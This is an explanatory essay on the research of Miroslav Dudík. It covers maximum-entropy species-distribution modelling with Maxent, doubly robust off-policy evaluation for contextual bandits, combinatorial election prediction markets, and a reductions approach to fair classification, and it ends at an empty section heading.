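# Miroslav Dudík: from maximum-entropy modelling at Princeton to algorithmic fairness at Microsoft Research New York

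## Princeton and the Maxent software: estimating distributions from few and biased samples (to 2008)

Miroslav (Miro) Dudík is a machine-learning researcher and a founding member of Microsoft Research's laboratory in New York City. Ecologists know him for Maxent, a program that maps where a plant or animal species can live. Computer scientists also know him for work on the fairness of predictive models, including the open-source project Fairlearn, which he started.

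Dudík came from Slovakia to Princeton University, where he became the first Princeton doctoral student of Robert Schapire, who had recently moved there from AT&T Labs. He completed his thesis in September 2007, then went on to Carnegie Mellon University and Yahoo!. The thesis is about density estimation, which means working out a probability distribution from samples. Its main application is estimating where a species lives from a few sightings, most of them made in places collectors could easily reach.

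### A problem from the museum

The application to ecology came from Steven Phillips, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs who normally worked on telecommunications networks. In the early 2000s he volunteered as a programmer at the American Museum of Natural History in New York, where ecologists were trying to predict the ranges of species from the museum's collection records. Phillips had no background in machine learning, so he asked Schapire, who was still at AT&T. He told Hance (2008, *How a researcher developed the world's most sophisticated program*) that Schapire suggested maximum entropy "without any hesitation". A first version of the software was ready within a couple of months.

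*No longer a black box* (Blair and Anderson, 2017) recounts that Dudík joined as a student and took up the technical difficulties. Robert Anderson, who co-wrote that history, was a postdoctoral researcher at the museum. His records of small mammals in Ecuador were an early test of the method, and he later worked with the three computer scientists to connect the mathematics to ecological theory.

Museum specimens show where a species has lived, but collections don't record the places where someone looked for it and found nothing. Most classification methods need examples of both. Rare species, which matter most for conservation, may have fewer than ten usable records. Collectors also tend to work near roads, towns and rivers, so the records overrepresent those places.

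### Maximum entropy

The method divides a map into cells. Each cell x has a list of features, which are numbers such as its annual rainfall or elevation, or simple functions of them such as the square of the rainfall. The aim is to estimate a probability distribution p over the cells, where p(x) is the chance that a sighting of the species falls in cell x. The sightings constrain p. If the species was seen at places with an average rainfall of 900 millimetres, then the average rainfall under p should also be 900 millimetres. Many distributions satisfy a handful of such constraints. The maximum-entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed for statistical inference in 1957, is to choose the most spread-out of them, the one with the largest entropy H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), because it assumes the least beyond what the sightings have established.

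To find this distribution, one attaches to each constraint a Lagrange multiplier λ_j, which acts as a price for violating it, and then maximizes the entropy plus the priced constraints with no restriction except that the probabilities sum to one. (Dudík's later work on fairness uses multipliers to enforce a different sort of constraint.) Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero gives

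p(x) = exp(λ·f(x)) / Z,

where f(x) is the list of features of cell x, λ·f(x) is their weighted sum, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. The map therefore depends on one weight per feature.

The more familiar method of maximum likelihood gives the same weights. It assumes the exponential form from the start and picks the weights that make the recorded sightings most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the log loss, the average of −ln p(x) over the sightings. The log loss equals ln Z minus the dot product of λ and the features' sample averages, so its slope with respect to λ_j is the model's average of feature j minus the sample average. These slopes are all zero exactly when the model's averages match the sample's, which is what maximum entropy with exact constraints requires.

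In an example with four cells, the rainfall values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the average rainfall at the sightings is 2. With no data, the best guess is a probability of 0.25 for each cell, which gives an average of 1.5. Matching the average of 2 exactly requires a weight of about 0.42 on rainfall, which changes the probabilities to roughly 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42.

### Loosening the constraints

Exact matching is unreliable when sightings are few. The average rainfall at five sightings will almost never equal the true average for the species, so the true distribution violates the constraints. The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. Dudík's thesis, *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation and Modeling Geographic Distributions of Species* (2007), illustrates this with ten records of the yellow-throated vireo, a North American songbird. Without any correction, the model concentrates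 its probability on a few cells whose conditions exactly match those at the recorded sites.

The central idea of the thesis is that the model's average of feature j need only lie within a margin β_j of the sample's average. Maximizing entropy over this larger set of distributions gives a flatter result. In the example, a margin of 0.25 allows any average between 1.75 and 2.25. The most spread-out distribution in that range has an average of 1.75, a weight of about 0.20, and probabilities of roughly 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.33. With a margin of 0.5 or more, the uniform distribution would satisfy the constraint and the weight would be exactly zero.

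The margins are equivalent to adding a penalty Σ β_j|λ_j| to the log loss. For a positive weight, the penalty adds β_j to the slope, so the minimum moves to the point where the model's average is β_j below the sample's. This is a form of regularization, which helps prevent the model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Jun'ichi Kazama and Jun'ichi Tsujii had already shown in 2003 that box-shaped margins correspond to this penalty. Dudík contributed a general theory that covers this and many other penalties, with guarantees on accuracy and algorithms that provably converge.

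The guarantee comes from comparing the model's log loss on future sightings with its loss on the recorded ones. The two differ by the sum, over all features, of each feature's weight λ times the gap between its sample average and its true average. If every gap is smaller than its margin, the penalized loss on the recorded sightings is an upper limit on the expected future loss, so minimizing it limits that loss too. For n features with values between 0 and 1 and m independent sightings, a standard inequality shows that a margin of β = √(ln(2n/δ)/(2m)) covers all the gaps at once with probability at least 1−δ. The fitted model's expected loss then exceeds that of any Gibbs distribution by at most 2β times the sum of that distribution's absolute weights.

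β depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. With 100 sightings, 1,000 features and 95% confidence, β is 0.23; a million features would raise it only to 0.30, while four times as many sightings would halve it. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire published this result in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (2007) and extended it to some infinite families of features. The result explains why a modeller with few records can still give the method a long list of features. However, the guarantee is only relative to the best Gibbs distribution, which may itself be poor if the features are the wrong ones, and it requires the sightings to be independent draws from the distribution one wants to know.

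Dudík also considered margins of this kind coarse because they treat every feature alike. In his experiments, he made each margin proportional to the feature's sample standard deviation divided by √m. He could also tighten the theoretical bound when the features had a known structure. For instance, a variable and its square cannot vary independently, and a constraint region that reflects this shrinks the bound by a factor of up to eight. An eightfold reduction under the ordinary margins would take 64 times as many sightings.

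### The first test against a rival

Phillips, Dudík and Schapire (2004), in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Species Distribution Modeling*, compared the method with GARP (Genetic Algorithm for Ruleset Prediction), a widely used program that also works without records of absence. They used 12 species from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, with between 78 and 2,773 presence records each, and made ten random splits of each species' records into equal training and test sets. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen cell with a record of the species above a randomly chosen cell without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

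With only the raw environmental variables as features, maximum entropy had an average AUC of 0.854, slightly worse than GARP's 0.862. Adding squares of the variables raised it to 0.910, and a set of threshold features, which record whether a variable exceeds some value, reached 0.919. Part of that lead arose because GARP's combined forecasts gave each cell one of only eleven scores, and a finer ranking tends to produce a higher AUC. Phillips and colleagues ran a second comparison in which both methods marked equally large areas as suitable. At the stricter of two common GARP settings, GARP missed 8.8% of the test sites, maximum entropy with threshold features missed 5.2%, and the version with squares and products of variables missed 4.9%. Both maximum entropy versions beat GARP on every species.

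They also found that 50 to 100 records were enough to bring the models with squares and products close to their best accuracy. But the training and test records came from the same roadside survey, so the experiment could not test how well the method would work when collectors' habits distorted only the training data.

### The large comparison and the default settings

A working group at the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) in California ran a harder test, and Jane Elith, Catherine Graham and colleagues published the results in 2006. The data covered 226 species in six regions, including Switzerland and the Australian wet tropics. The group trained models on museum and herbarium records, with a median of 57 per species and as few as two for some, then tested them on separate, planned surveys that had recorded absences as well as presences.

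By Dudík's account, the twelve methods fell roughly into three groups, with Maxent in the top one alongside boosted regression trees and two others. Maxent was the only one of the four designed for presence records alone. Phillips, Schapire and Dudík were among the paper's authors, so this was not an outside assessment of their program, but the survey data provided a much more independent test than the random splits of 2004.

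The comparison also provided data for choosing default settings. In *Modeling of species distributions with Maxent*, Phillips and Dudík (2008) argued for such defaults because tuning each species separately takes too long, or is unreliable when data are scarce, and because many users lack the statistical training for it. In his thesis, Dudík tested penalties and feature types on eight species per region, using only presence records. The resulting rules allow more complex models when there are more records. Below ten records, the program uses only the plain variables and indicators of categories such as soil type. It adds squares at ten records, hinge features, which let the response to a variable bend at a chosen point, at 15, and products and thresholds at 80.

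To measure how much accuracy these defaults lost, Dudík deliberately tuned the penalties on the test surveys. The defaults gave an average AUC of 0.726. The best single set of penalties added 0.006, and tuning separately for each region added 0.014. This is good evidence for the defaults, but the maps' average AUC was still below 0.75, the level above which ecologists commonly regard a model as potentially useful. In the Canadian region the average was 0.594, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Dudík attributed this low score to the way collectors had gathered the records.

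### Correcting for where collectors went

If collectors visit cell x with probability σ(x), then sightings arise in proportion to p(x)σ(x), and a model fitted to them partly describes where the collectors went. Dudík worked out two remedies. The first corrects the averages before fitting by weighting each sighting in inverse proportion to σ, so a record from a cell visited four times as often as another gets a quarter of the weight. It also widens the margins to allow for the extra uncertainty. The second fits the biased distribution first, using σ instead of the uniform distribution as the starting guess, and then divides σ out.

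Nobody knows σ exactly, but the records of other species indicate where people have been. The version that worked best in practice replaced the full set of map cells with the places where collectors had recorded any species of the same group (any bird, for a model of one bird species). Ecologists had already used this "target-group background" with regression methods. It raised Dudík's average AUC from 0.726 to 0.757, more than twice the gain available from perfect tuning, and the Canadian average from 0.594 to 0.719. The score fell only in South America, from 0.796 to 0.793. The regression methods he compared also improved, so the benefit was not specific to maximum entropy.

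Correcting the averages has the strongest mathematical guarantee, yet in an earlier round of experiments it lowered AUC in five of the six regions. All the corrections also gave a worse log loss on average than no correction. Dudík suggested that the test surveys might share some of the collectors' bias, in which case a model that kept the bias would score better on log loss, but he could not determine whether this was the case.

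Dudík developed another extension for species with very few records, working with David Blei, a reader of his thesis who had encouraged him to study several distributions at once. It constrains the averages for a whole group, such as all birds, as well as for each species. In a simulation, two invented species both preferred dry places but differed in the temperatures they preferred. When one had few sightings, the model used the group's weight for rainfall and took the weight for temperature from that species' own data. On real records from the Australian wet tropics, using a single shared group improved the likelihood of held-out sightings for 19 of 20 species. The worst result was for a species in New South Wales with only four training records, but its evaluation was also the least reliable.

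### Credit, and the "black box"

In the acknowledgements, Dudík calls Phillips "the main creator of the Maxent software" and writes that he and Schapire "furnished small parts and pieces". The publications partly support this account. Phillips, Anderson and Schapire wrote *Maximum entropy modeling of species geographic distributions* (2006), which introduced the program to ecologists, without Dudík. His contribution lies more in the theory of the margins, bias correction and the tuned defaults.

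By 2008 people in about 60 countries had downloaded Maxent, Hance reported, and conservation scientists had used it to help map 2,315 species in Madagascar. Blair and Anderson described it in 2017 as the most widely used algorithm for modelling species' distributions. The mathematics was public, but AT&T owned the source code, and users often called the software a "black box" because they could not check how it carried out the calculations.

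In early 2016 Dudík mentioned to Anderson that AT&T had approved the code's release. The new version, 3.4.0, came out in 2017 under the permissive MIT licence, and the museum hosted it. *Opening the black box*, by Phillips, Anderson and colleagues, described the changes. Phillips also wrote maxnet, a package of about 200 lines that fits the same kind of model with standard statistical software, so users now had another way to check the method. But the data from the NCEAS comparison were still not public.

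The release also adopted a newer interpretation of Maxent. Several statisticians had shown in 2012 and 2013 that the method's weights are identical to those of an inhomogeneous Poisson process, a standard model of points scattered at random on a map, more densely in some places than in others. Under this interpretation, the program's raw output estimates relative abundance, so a cell with twice the value should hold twice as many individuals. That holds only if sampling effort is even, which Phillips and colleagues called an unlikely assumption.

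Many users want the probability that a species is present, but presence records alone cannot supply it. As Dudík had noted in his thesis, they show how sightings are spread over the map but not how common the species is overall. In the Poisson model, a plot with an expected count of μ individuals contains at least one with probability 1 − exp(−μ), but turning relative abundance into μ requires a constant that the records do not contain. Maxent sets this constant by convention. It assigns an expected count of one to a "typical" location of the species, which gives a probability of about 0.63 there whether the species is abundant or rare. The convention implies a plot size, but that size is unknown. The formula also assumes that presence at one site is independent of presence at neighbouring sites, which is false for flocking birds and territorial mammals. An independent count of the population,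 even at a few sites, would let users replace the convention with an estimate.

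## Carnegie Mellon, Yahoo! and the founding of Microsoft Research New York (2008 to 2017)

After Princeton, Dudík worked with Geoffrey Gordon in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. In *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games*, Dudík and Gordon (2009) studied games with several turns in which players lack some information, as in poker. They looked for correlated equilibria, in which a moderator suggests moves to each player, as a traffic light does for drivers at a crossing, and nobody gains by ignoring the advice.

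A game can have many such equilibria. Their method approximates the one with maximum entropy, much as Maxent picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the sightings. Each constraint requires that players not gain from one way of disobeying the moderator. The algorithm samples plays of the game, finds the most profitable deviation, increases the penalty on it and samples again, until no deviation gains more than a small margin. They ran it on grid games with up to 400 players and on a three-player poker game with eight cards and one round of betting. The poker game is tiny by the standards of two-player poker research, but games with more than two players are generally much harder, and they believed no existing technique could have solved theirs.

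### From Yahoo! to Microsoft

By 2011 Dudík was at Yahoo! Research in New York. John Langford, who became one of his closest collaborators, had worked there since 2006. In April 2012 Yahoo! announced it would cut 2,000 jobs, about 14% of its workforce, and research staff were among those affected, according to *Microsoft Taps Yahoo Scientists for New York Research Lab*, carried by MacSurfer.

Microsoft opened its New York laboratory on 3 May with 15 founding researchers. Jennifer Chayes, who already ran the company's New England laboratory, took charge of both. Most of the 15 came from Yahoo! Research, Chayes wrote in *Start Spreading the News*. Computational Complexity's *Microsoft Saves Yahoo NY Researchers* (2012) put the number at 13, while BGR's *Microsoft hires 14 Yahoo researchers for new NYC lab* put it at 14. Langford told Knies in *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab* that he valued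 Microsoft's speed, its tradition of basic research and its support for Vowpal Wabbit, his machine-learning software.

Dudík, Langford and Alekh Agarwal made up the machine-learning group, as Chayes recounted at the end of the first year. The other founders worked on economics, social science and information retrieval. The economics group included David Pennock and David Rothschild, with whom Dudík built an election market. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, whose research spans machine learning and economics, arrived that autumn. Schapire, Dudík's doctoral adviser, and Hanna Wallach joined later. By 2014 Dudík was a Senior Researcher.

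### Judging a new rule by old records

Dudík and Langford had begun their main joint work at Yahoo!, on the contextual bandit problem, in which a system chooses an action based on the situation and receives information about the result of that action only. For example, a website that shows a visitor one news story or advertisement can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on something else. Doctors face the same difficulty, because they see how a patient fares on one treatment but not on the alternatives.

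Suppose the site has a new rule for choosing stories. Trying it on real visitors is slow and expensive, so the site's operators would rather use records made under the old rule to estimate how well the new one would perform. This is called off-policy evaluation. One of the two methods that already existed, the direct method, fits a model that predicts the reward of each action, then averages the predictions for the actions the new rule would take. If the model is wrong, more records from the same site may not correct the estimate.

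The alternative, inverse propensity scoring, uses the recorded rewards directly instead of the model. It keeps only the rewards from records in which the old rule took the action the new rule would take, and divides each by the probability that the old rule would take that action. Dudík had used the same idea in his thesis when he gave more weight to sightings from places that collectors seldom visited. The estimate is correct on average if the probabilities are right, but when they are small, a few records with very large weights can largely determine it.

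### The doubly robust estimator

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two methods. (Lihong Li worked at Yahoo!'s laboratory in Santa Clara.) For every record, their estimator starts with the model's predicted reward for the new rule's action. If the old rule took that same action, the estimator adds a correction, which is the observed reward minus the predicted reward, divided by the logging probability. The estimate is the average over all n records:

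V = (1/n) Σ [ r̂(x, π(x)) + 1{a = π(x)} · (r − r̂(x, a)) / p ].

Here x is the situation, a is the recorded action, r is its reward, and p is the old rule's probability of choosing it. π(x) is the action the new rule would choose, r̂ is the model's prediction, and 1{…} equals one when the two actions match and zero otherwise.

Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 0.10 for a record and the logging probability is 0.25. If the actions match and the visitor clicked, the record contributes 0.10 + (1 − 0.10)/0.25 = 3.7. If they match and the visitor didn't click, it contributes −0.30. If they don't match, it contributes just the prediction, 0.10. Only the average of these contributions is meaningful as an estimate of the click rate.

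Suppose that the true click rate is 0.20, so the model is wrong. The actions match in a quarter of the records, and in those records the reward exceeds the prediction by 0.10 on average. Dividing by the logging probability of 0.25 offsets the fact that only a quarter of the records match, so the corrections add 0.10 on average and the estimate averages the correct 0.20. If instead the model is right and the logging probability is wrong, the gaps average zero, and so do the corrections, whatever number they are divided by. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the logging probability is right.

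In practice both models are usually a little wrong. Dudík and colleagues showed that the error of the average is then the product of the two models' errors, averaged over situations. In the example, someone who believes the logging probability is 0.5 rather than 0.25 would get an average of 0.15, while either of the older methods would give 0.10. This analysis was the most original part of the paper, since earlier theory had mostly dealt with very large samples or assumed that one of the models was correct.

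The estimator came from statistics, where the technique goes back to work on surveys and regression in the 1970s. Deepak Agarwal had pointed the three researchers to it. In 2011 they wrote that nobody had studied this form for learning decision rules. However, the longer version, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014), notes that an estimator Murphy, van der Laan and Robins published in 2001 for medical treatment rules reduces to the same formula.

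### Tests on labelled data and website visits

Ordinary bandit records do not contain the right answer needed to check an estimate, so Dudík and colleagues used nine public classification datasets in which every example has a known label. They treated each possible label as an action, drew one at random for each example and revealed only whether it was correct. They then estimated a classifier's error rate from these partial records, 500 times per dataset, and compared the estimates with the true rate.

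On a dataset of printed capital letters, the root mean squared error was 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for inverse propensity scoring and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. Across the nine datasets, the doubly robust estimator beat inverse propensity scoring on seven, tied on one and was slightly worse on one (0.016 against 0.015), so the abstract's claim that it "uniformly improves" on existing techniques was a bit too strong.

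The gains were larger when they used the estimates to learn a new classifier. They filled in an estimated loss for every label missing from the records, which turned each record into an example for cost-sensitive classification, where each prediction has its own cost. They could then train the classifier with any standard algorithm for that problem. Solving a new problem by calling an algorithm for a standard one is known as a reduction, and Dudík later used the same strategy in the fairness paper with Agarwal, Langford and Wallach. On one set of handwritten digits, the learned classifier's error fell from 64% with inverse propensity scoring to 9% with the doubly robust losses. The doubly robust version had lower error on all nine datasets with both of the learning algorithms they tried, although on one dataset the error fell only from 8.9% to 8.3%.

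A further experiment used visits to a large internet portal in March 2010. The data covered about 3.9 million browser cookies, each standing for a user, with an average of 23.8 visits. The researchers drew samples that favoured some users and tried to estimate the average number of visits from them. The doubly robust estimator's error was on average 13.6% lower than that of inverse propensity scoring, and the difference was larger in small samples. The gain was much smaller than on the digits, and is probably closer to what a practitioner should expect when only a simple linear model is available.

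All these tests favoured the method in one respect, because the experimenters had chosen the logging probabilities and so knew them exactly, and in the classification tests no probability was below 1 in 26.

### When the old rule rarely took the action

Small logging probabilities remain the main weakness. In the earlier example, with a true click rate of 0.20 and a logging probability of 0.25, each record's contribution has a variance of 0.76 under inverse propensity scoring. The doubly robust estimator reduces this to 0.67 with the mistaken prediction of 0.10, and to only 0.64 with a perfect prediction. The remaining variance is the variance of the clicks themselves, which no model of the average can remove, divided by the logging probability. If that probability is 0.01, the variance with a perfect model is 16. Ten thousand records would then give a standard error of 0.04 on a click rate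 of 0.20, which is too large for most decisions about a website.

One remedy in the 2014 paper is to replace small probabilities with larger ones. If the estimator uses 0.05 in place of 0.01, the variance with a perfect model drops from 16 to 0.64. However, four-fifths of any error in the model's prediction then stays in the estimate, so the change is worthwhile only if the model is reasonably accurate.

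Dudík returned to this trade-off in 2017, when he, Yu-Xiang Wang and Agarwal proposed an estimator that relies on the model alone wherever the weights would be too large. He worked on it again in 2020 with three co-authors, led by Yi Su, and they shrank the weights by an amount chosen to balance the two kinds of error. Neither approach can recover information missing from the records. If the old rule almost never showed a story, the site has to trust a model or show the story to more people.

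Dudík also studied how to evaluate a rule that changes as it learns, where each choice depends on the data seen so far. A simple method is to replay old records and keep only those the learner could have produced itself, but this discards most of the data. In *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues kept more of the records by accepting a small, controlled bias, and used doubly robust estimates to reduce the noise.

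### A market that prices combinations

During these years Dudík also worked on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if Barack Obama wins Ohio. If it sells for 60 cents, the traders collectively think he has about a 60% chance.

Markets such as Intrade, an Irish exchange, ran each contract separately. The price of "Mitt Romney to sweep the first five primaries including Iowa" could therefore rise above the price of "Romney to win Iowa", even though a sweep cannot be more likely than a win in Iowa. A trader who noticed could make a certain profit, but that rewards quick arithmetic more than knowledge of politics. An exchange also needs a buyer and a seller for the same contract. With 51 contests (the 50 states and the District of Columbia), there are more than two quadrillion possible results, so a person who wants to bet on an unusual combination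 may never find someone to take the other side.

An automated market maker solves the second problem by always quoting a price. The standard version, by the economist Robin Hanson, raises the price of an outcome as people buy it. Its prices have the same exponential form as Maxent's probabilities, with the number of shares sold in place of the weighted features. A setting called liquidity controls how fast prices move. With a liquidity of 100 and a starting price of 50 cents, buying 100 shares costs about $62 and raises the price to 73 cents.

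However, keeping every combination consistent is computationally intractable. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock settled for keeping many of them consistent in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, which they wrote at Yahoo! and published in 2012. Their market maker prices small groups of related contracts separately, which is quick, and then looks for violations of rules that any set of probabilities must obey.

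Suppose that "Republicans win Florida" costs 50 cents, "Republicans win Florida and Ohio" costs 30, and "Republicans win Florida but lose Ohio" costs 15. The last two prices should add up to the first, but they add up to 45. Anyone could buy both parts, sell the whole and keep 5 cents. The market maker makes this trade itself, which pushes the two lower prices up and the higher one down until the two add up to the first. A bet on Florida can therefore change the price of a combination that nobody has traded. One procedure for making these adjustments is modelled on an algorithm from Dudík's 2007 maximum-entropy work, where the constraints were averages of rainfall and temperature.

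They tested the design on more than 300,000 probability estimates that 16,000 people had given before the 2008 election, treating each estimate as a trader with a fixed budget. With only ten states, where exact calculation was feasible, the approximate market forecast about as well as an exact one. With all 50 states, it forecast better than separate markets unless the budgets were very small. But each simulated trader traded only once and did not adjust to prices, so the experiment could not show how people would behave.

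### The 2012 election

Dudík, Lahaie, Pennock and Rothschild opened a real version, WiseQ, on 16 September 2012. It used play money and gave each player 1,400 points. People could bet that Romney would win Ohio yet lose the election, that one party would take both Ohio and Pennsylvania, or that Romney would win after a bad jobs report. They could also bet that Democratic states would form an unbroken path from Canada to Mexico.

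Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues reported in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* that 437 people had made 3,137 trades by election day. More than a third of the traders had bet on at least one combination. Of the 514 different bets, 261 had only one buyer, which is good evidence that an ordinary exchange would have failed.

The market also estimated how likely one outcome was if another occurred, which separate forecasts of each outcome do not show. On 4 October, the morning after the first presidential debate, it gave Romney a 17% chance of winning the presidency. That rose to only 41% if he won Ohio, while Obama's chance was over 90% if Obama won the state.

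The researchers compared WiseQ with PredictWise, Rothschild's own forecast, which combined polls, other prediction markets and a statistical model. WiseQ was more accurate on the presidential race in individual states for most of the period and slightly less accurate on the Senate. It also did better on pairs of states, but PredictWise did not forecast pairs, so the researchers had to derive those forecasts with rough rules of thumb.

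It is less clear how much of this came from the traders. The opening prices for the presidential race were already very good, and trading improved them little. The traders helped more in the Senate, House and governor's races, where the opening prices were worse. When the researchers replayed the trades under different liquidity settings, the best setting was about 3,000 for presidential bets and about 20 for these other races, where fewer people traded. The real market had used one setting for everything, between 350 and 1,000.

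The replays also mostly supported the consistency rules. On the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, a market with the rules beat separate markets in every group of bets. On squared error, it was clearly better only for the Senate, House and governors, and separate markets were slightly better on the presidential bets. The evidence comes from one election, in which the states' results were far from independent.

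Rothschild's prediction engine, on which Pennock and Dudík collaborated, called every state except Florida correctly on election night, according to Chayes. Most states were never in doubt, so 50 correct calls out of 51 is less impressive than it sounds. Florida was nearly even, and WiseQ had opened with the Democrats at 51% there.

The 2012 design still left some opportunities for guaranteed profit, which Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) addressed with integer programming, a family of methods for optimizing over yes-or-no choices. Vaughan also joined this research, and in 2017 she, Dudík, Lahaie and Ryan Rogers published an analysis that separated the sources of error in a market's forecast, including the market maker's design.

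## The first fairness work: turning fair classification into ordinary classification (2017 to 2019)

Dudík seems never to have explained in public why he took up fairness, so the order of his publications is the best guide. In 2017 he, Agarwal, Langford and Alina Beygelzimer presented a paper at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Beygelzimer, then at Yahoo! Research in New York, had published on reductions with Langford since 2005. Wallach joined the four for the full version, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The paper shows how to make almost any yes-or-no classifier satisfy a chosen definition of fairness by retraining it several times on reweighted data.

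Dudík, Langford, Wallach and Agarwal gave two reasons for the work in the Microsoft Research blog post *Machine Learning for fair decisions* (2018). Systems that learn from past decisions about jobs, loans or parole tend to repeat the prejudices in those decisions. Correcting such systems could also take months of research and engineering for each pairing of a classifier type with a fairness definition. A reduction helps with the second problem because it leaves the existing learning algorithm unchanged.

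Some earlier methods built fairness into a single kind of classifier, often by replacing the definition of fairness with a weaker condition, such as zero correlation between the predictions and race. Others altered the training data beforehand, but a single altered dataset had to serve every learning algorithm, and the resulting classifiers often remained substantially unfair. A third approach adjusted a finished classifier's outputs separately for each group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published a provably fair method of this kind in 2016, but it requires each person's protected attribute (such as race or sex) at the time of the decision, when a lender may not have it, and it can miss the most accurate fair classifier.

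### Two definitions as linear constraints

Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate. It is stricter than the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed, requires equal rates across groups only among people with the same true label. In hiring, for example, a qualified applicant's chance of selection must not depend on their group, and neither must an unqualified applicant's.

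Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B are qualified. A perfect classifier selects 60% of A and 40% of B, so it violates demographic parity. A classifier that selects exactly the qualified applicants in A and a random 60% of B satisfies demographic parity. Equalized odds permits the perfect classifier but rules out the second classifier, which gives qualified applicants a 100% chance of selection in A but only a 60% chance in B.

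Demographic parity gives each group two constraints, r_a − r ≤ ε and r − r_a ≤ ε, where r_a is the share of group a that a classifier selects, r is the share of everyone it selects, and ε is a small allowed difference. Two groups need four inequalities. Equalized odds applies the same pair separately to people with positive labels and people with negative labels, so two groups need eight.

The constraints are linear in the mixture of classifiers. If a system uses one classifier for a random 30% of decisions and another for the rest, its selection rate in any group is 0.3 times the first classifier's rate plus 0.7 times the second's. Several other fairness definitions fit this form, but predictive parity and calibration do not. Predictive parity requires that the people a classifier selects turn out to be qualified equally often in every group. This rate is an average over the people selected,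 who differ from one classifier to another, so the constraint is not linear. Calibration is not linear for the same reason, so the method cannot ensure that a risk score of 70% means the same thing for every group.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that imposing several definitions of fairness at once can also make the guarantees meaningless. In the example, the groups have different shares of qualified people. A classifier that exactly satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds must therefore select qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, so even the most accurate such classifier is of little use.

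### Pricing unfairness

The algorithm attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ_k, a price like those in Maxent, to each inequality k. It then works with a single quantity,

L = error + Σ λ_k (v_k − ε),

where the error is the share of wrong predictions on the training data and v_k is the left-hand side of the inequality, such as r_a − r. Agarwal and colleagues treated the problem as a game. One player chooses classifiers to make L small, while the other sets the prices, up to a total of B, to make L large.

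The prices depend on running scores θ_k, which all start at zero:

λ_k = B exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)).

In the first round all the penalties are equal. The penalty for selecting too many people from a group cancels the penalty for selecting too few, so the learner trains an ordinary classifier. The algorithm then measures the classifier's violation v_k of each constraint and adds η(v_k − ε) to that constraint's score, where η is a small step size. This raises the scores of violated constraints and lowers those of satisfied ones. It is the exponentiated-gradient update, which Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth published in 1997.

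Once the penalties for violating the fairness constraints are set, finding the classifier with the lowest L is a cost-sensitive classification problem, as in Dudík's work on bandit records. A standard learning algorithm can solve it without being given the fairness definition or anyone's group.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the net price is 0.2 for selecting too many people from A and zero for B. Selecting one more person from A raises r_A by twice as much as r, because A is half the population. The added cost is therefore 0.2/0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Selecting one more person from B raises only r, which narrows the gap, so it earns a discount of 0.2. With the usual cost of 1 for a mistake, the four kinds of example look like this:

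| Group | Recorded label | Cost of a negative prediction | Cost of a positive prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (selected too often) | Positive | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A (selected too often) | Negative | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | Positive | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | Negative | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Much learning software takes a label and a weight for each example instead of two costs. The label is the prediction with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the costs. With an adjustment of 0.2, the labels stay as recorded. If the adjustment were 1.5, a positive example from A would have a cost of 1.5 if predicted positive and 1 if predicted negative, so the learner would receive it as a negative example with a weight of 0.5.

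An unweighted classifier should give a positive prediction to applicants the learner cannot tell apart if more than half of them have positive labels. The new weights raise this threshold to 60% in group A and lower it to 40% in group B. If the data do not include applicants' group, the learner can apply different thresholds only through related features, such as postcode.

Suppose the allowance is one percentage point and the next classifier selects 45% of A and 40% of B. The overall rate is 42.5%, so A is 2.5 points above it and the score for that constraint rises again. The rounds stop when neither player could improve its result by more than a tolerance ν against the other's average play.

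The algorithm returns the whole series of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each new person. This can give a better balance of accuracy and fairness than any single classifier. If one classifier's selection rate is ten points higher in A than in B, and another's is ten points lower, using each classifier half the time makes the rates equal.

Yoav Freund and Schapire had shown in 1996 that average play in such a game converges to an equilibrium, and Agarwal and colleagues used this result to put an upper bound on the number of rounds needed. With two groups, B = 100 and ν = 0.01, it can take up to 2.6 billion rounds to guarantee that the violation of demographic parity on the training data exceeds the allowance by no more than about one percentage point. In practice, about five rounds are enough, according to the Microsoft Research post.

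The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for the weighted data, but common learners only approximate this classifier. On new data, the fairness error depends on the size of each group. For most types of classifier, the bound on this error is about ten times as large for a group with 100 examples as for one with 10,000.

### The resemblance to Maxent

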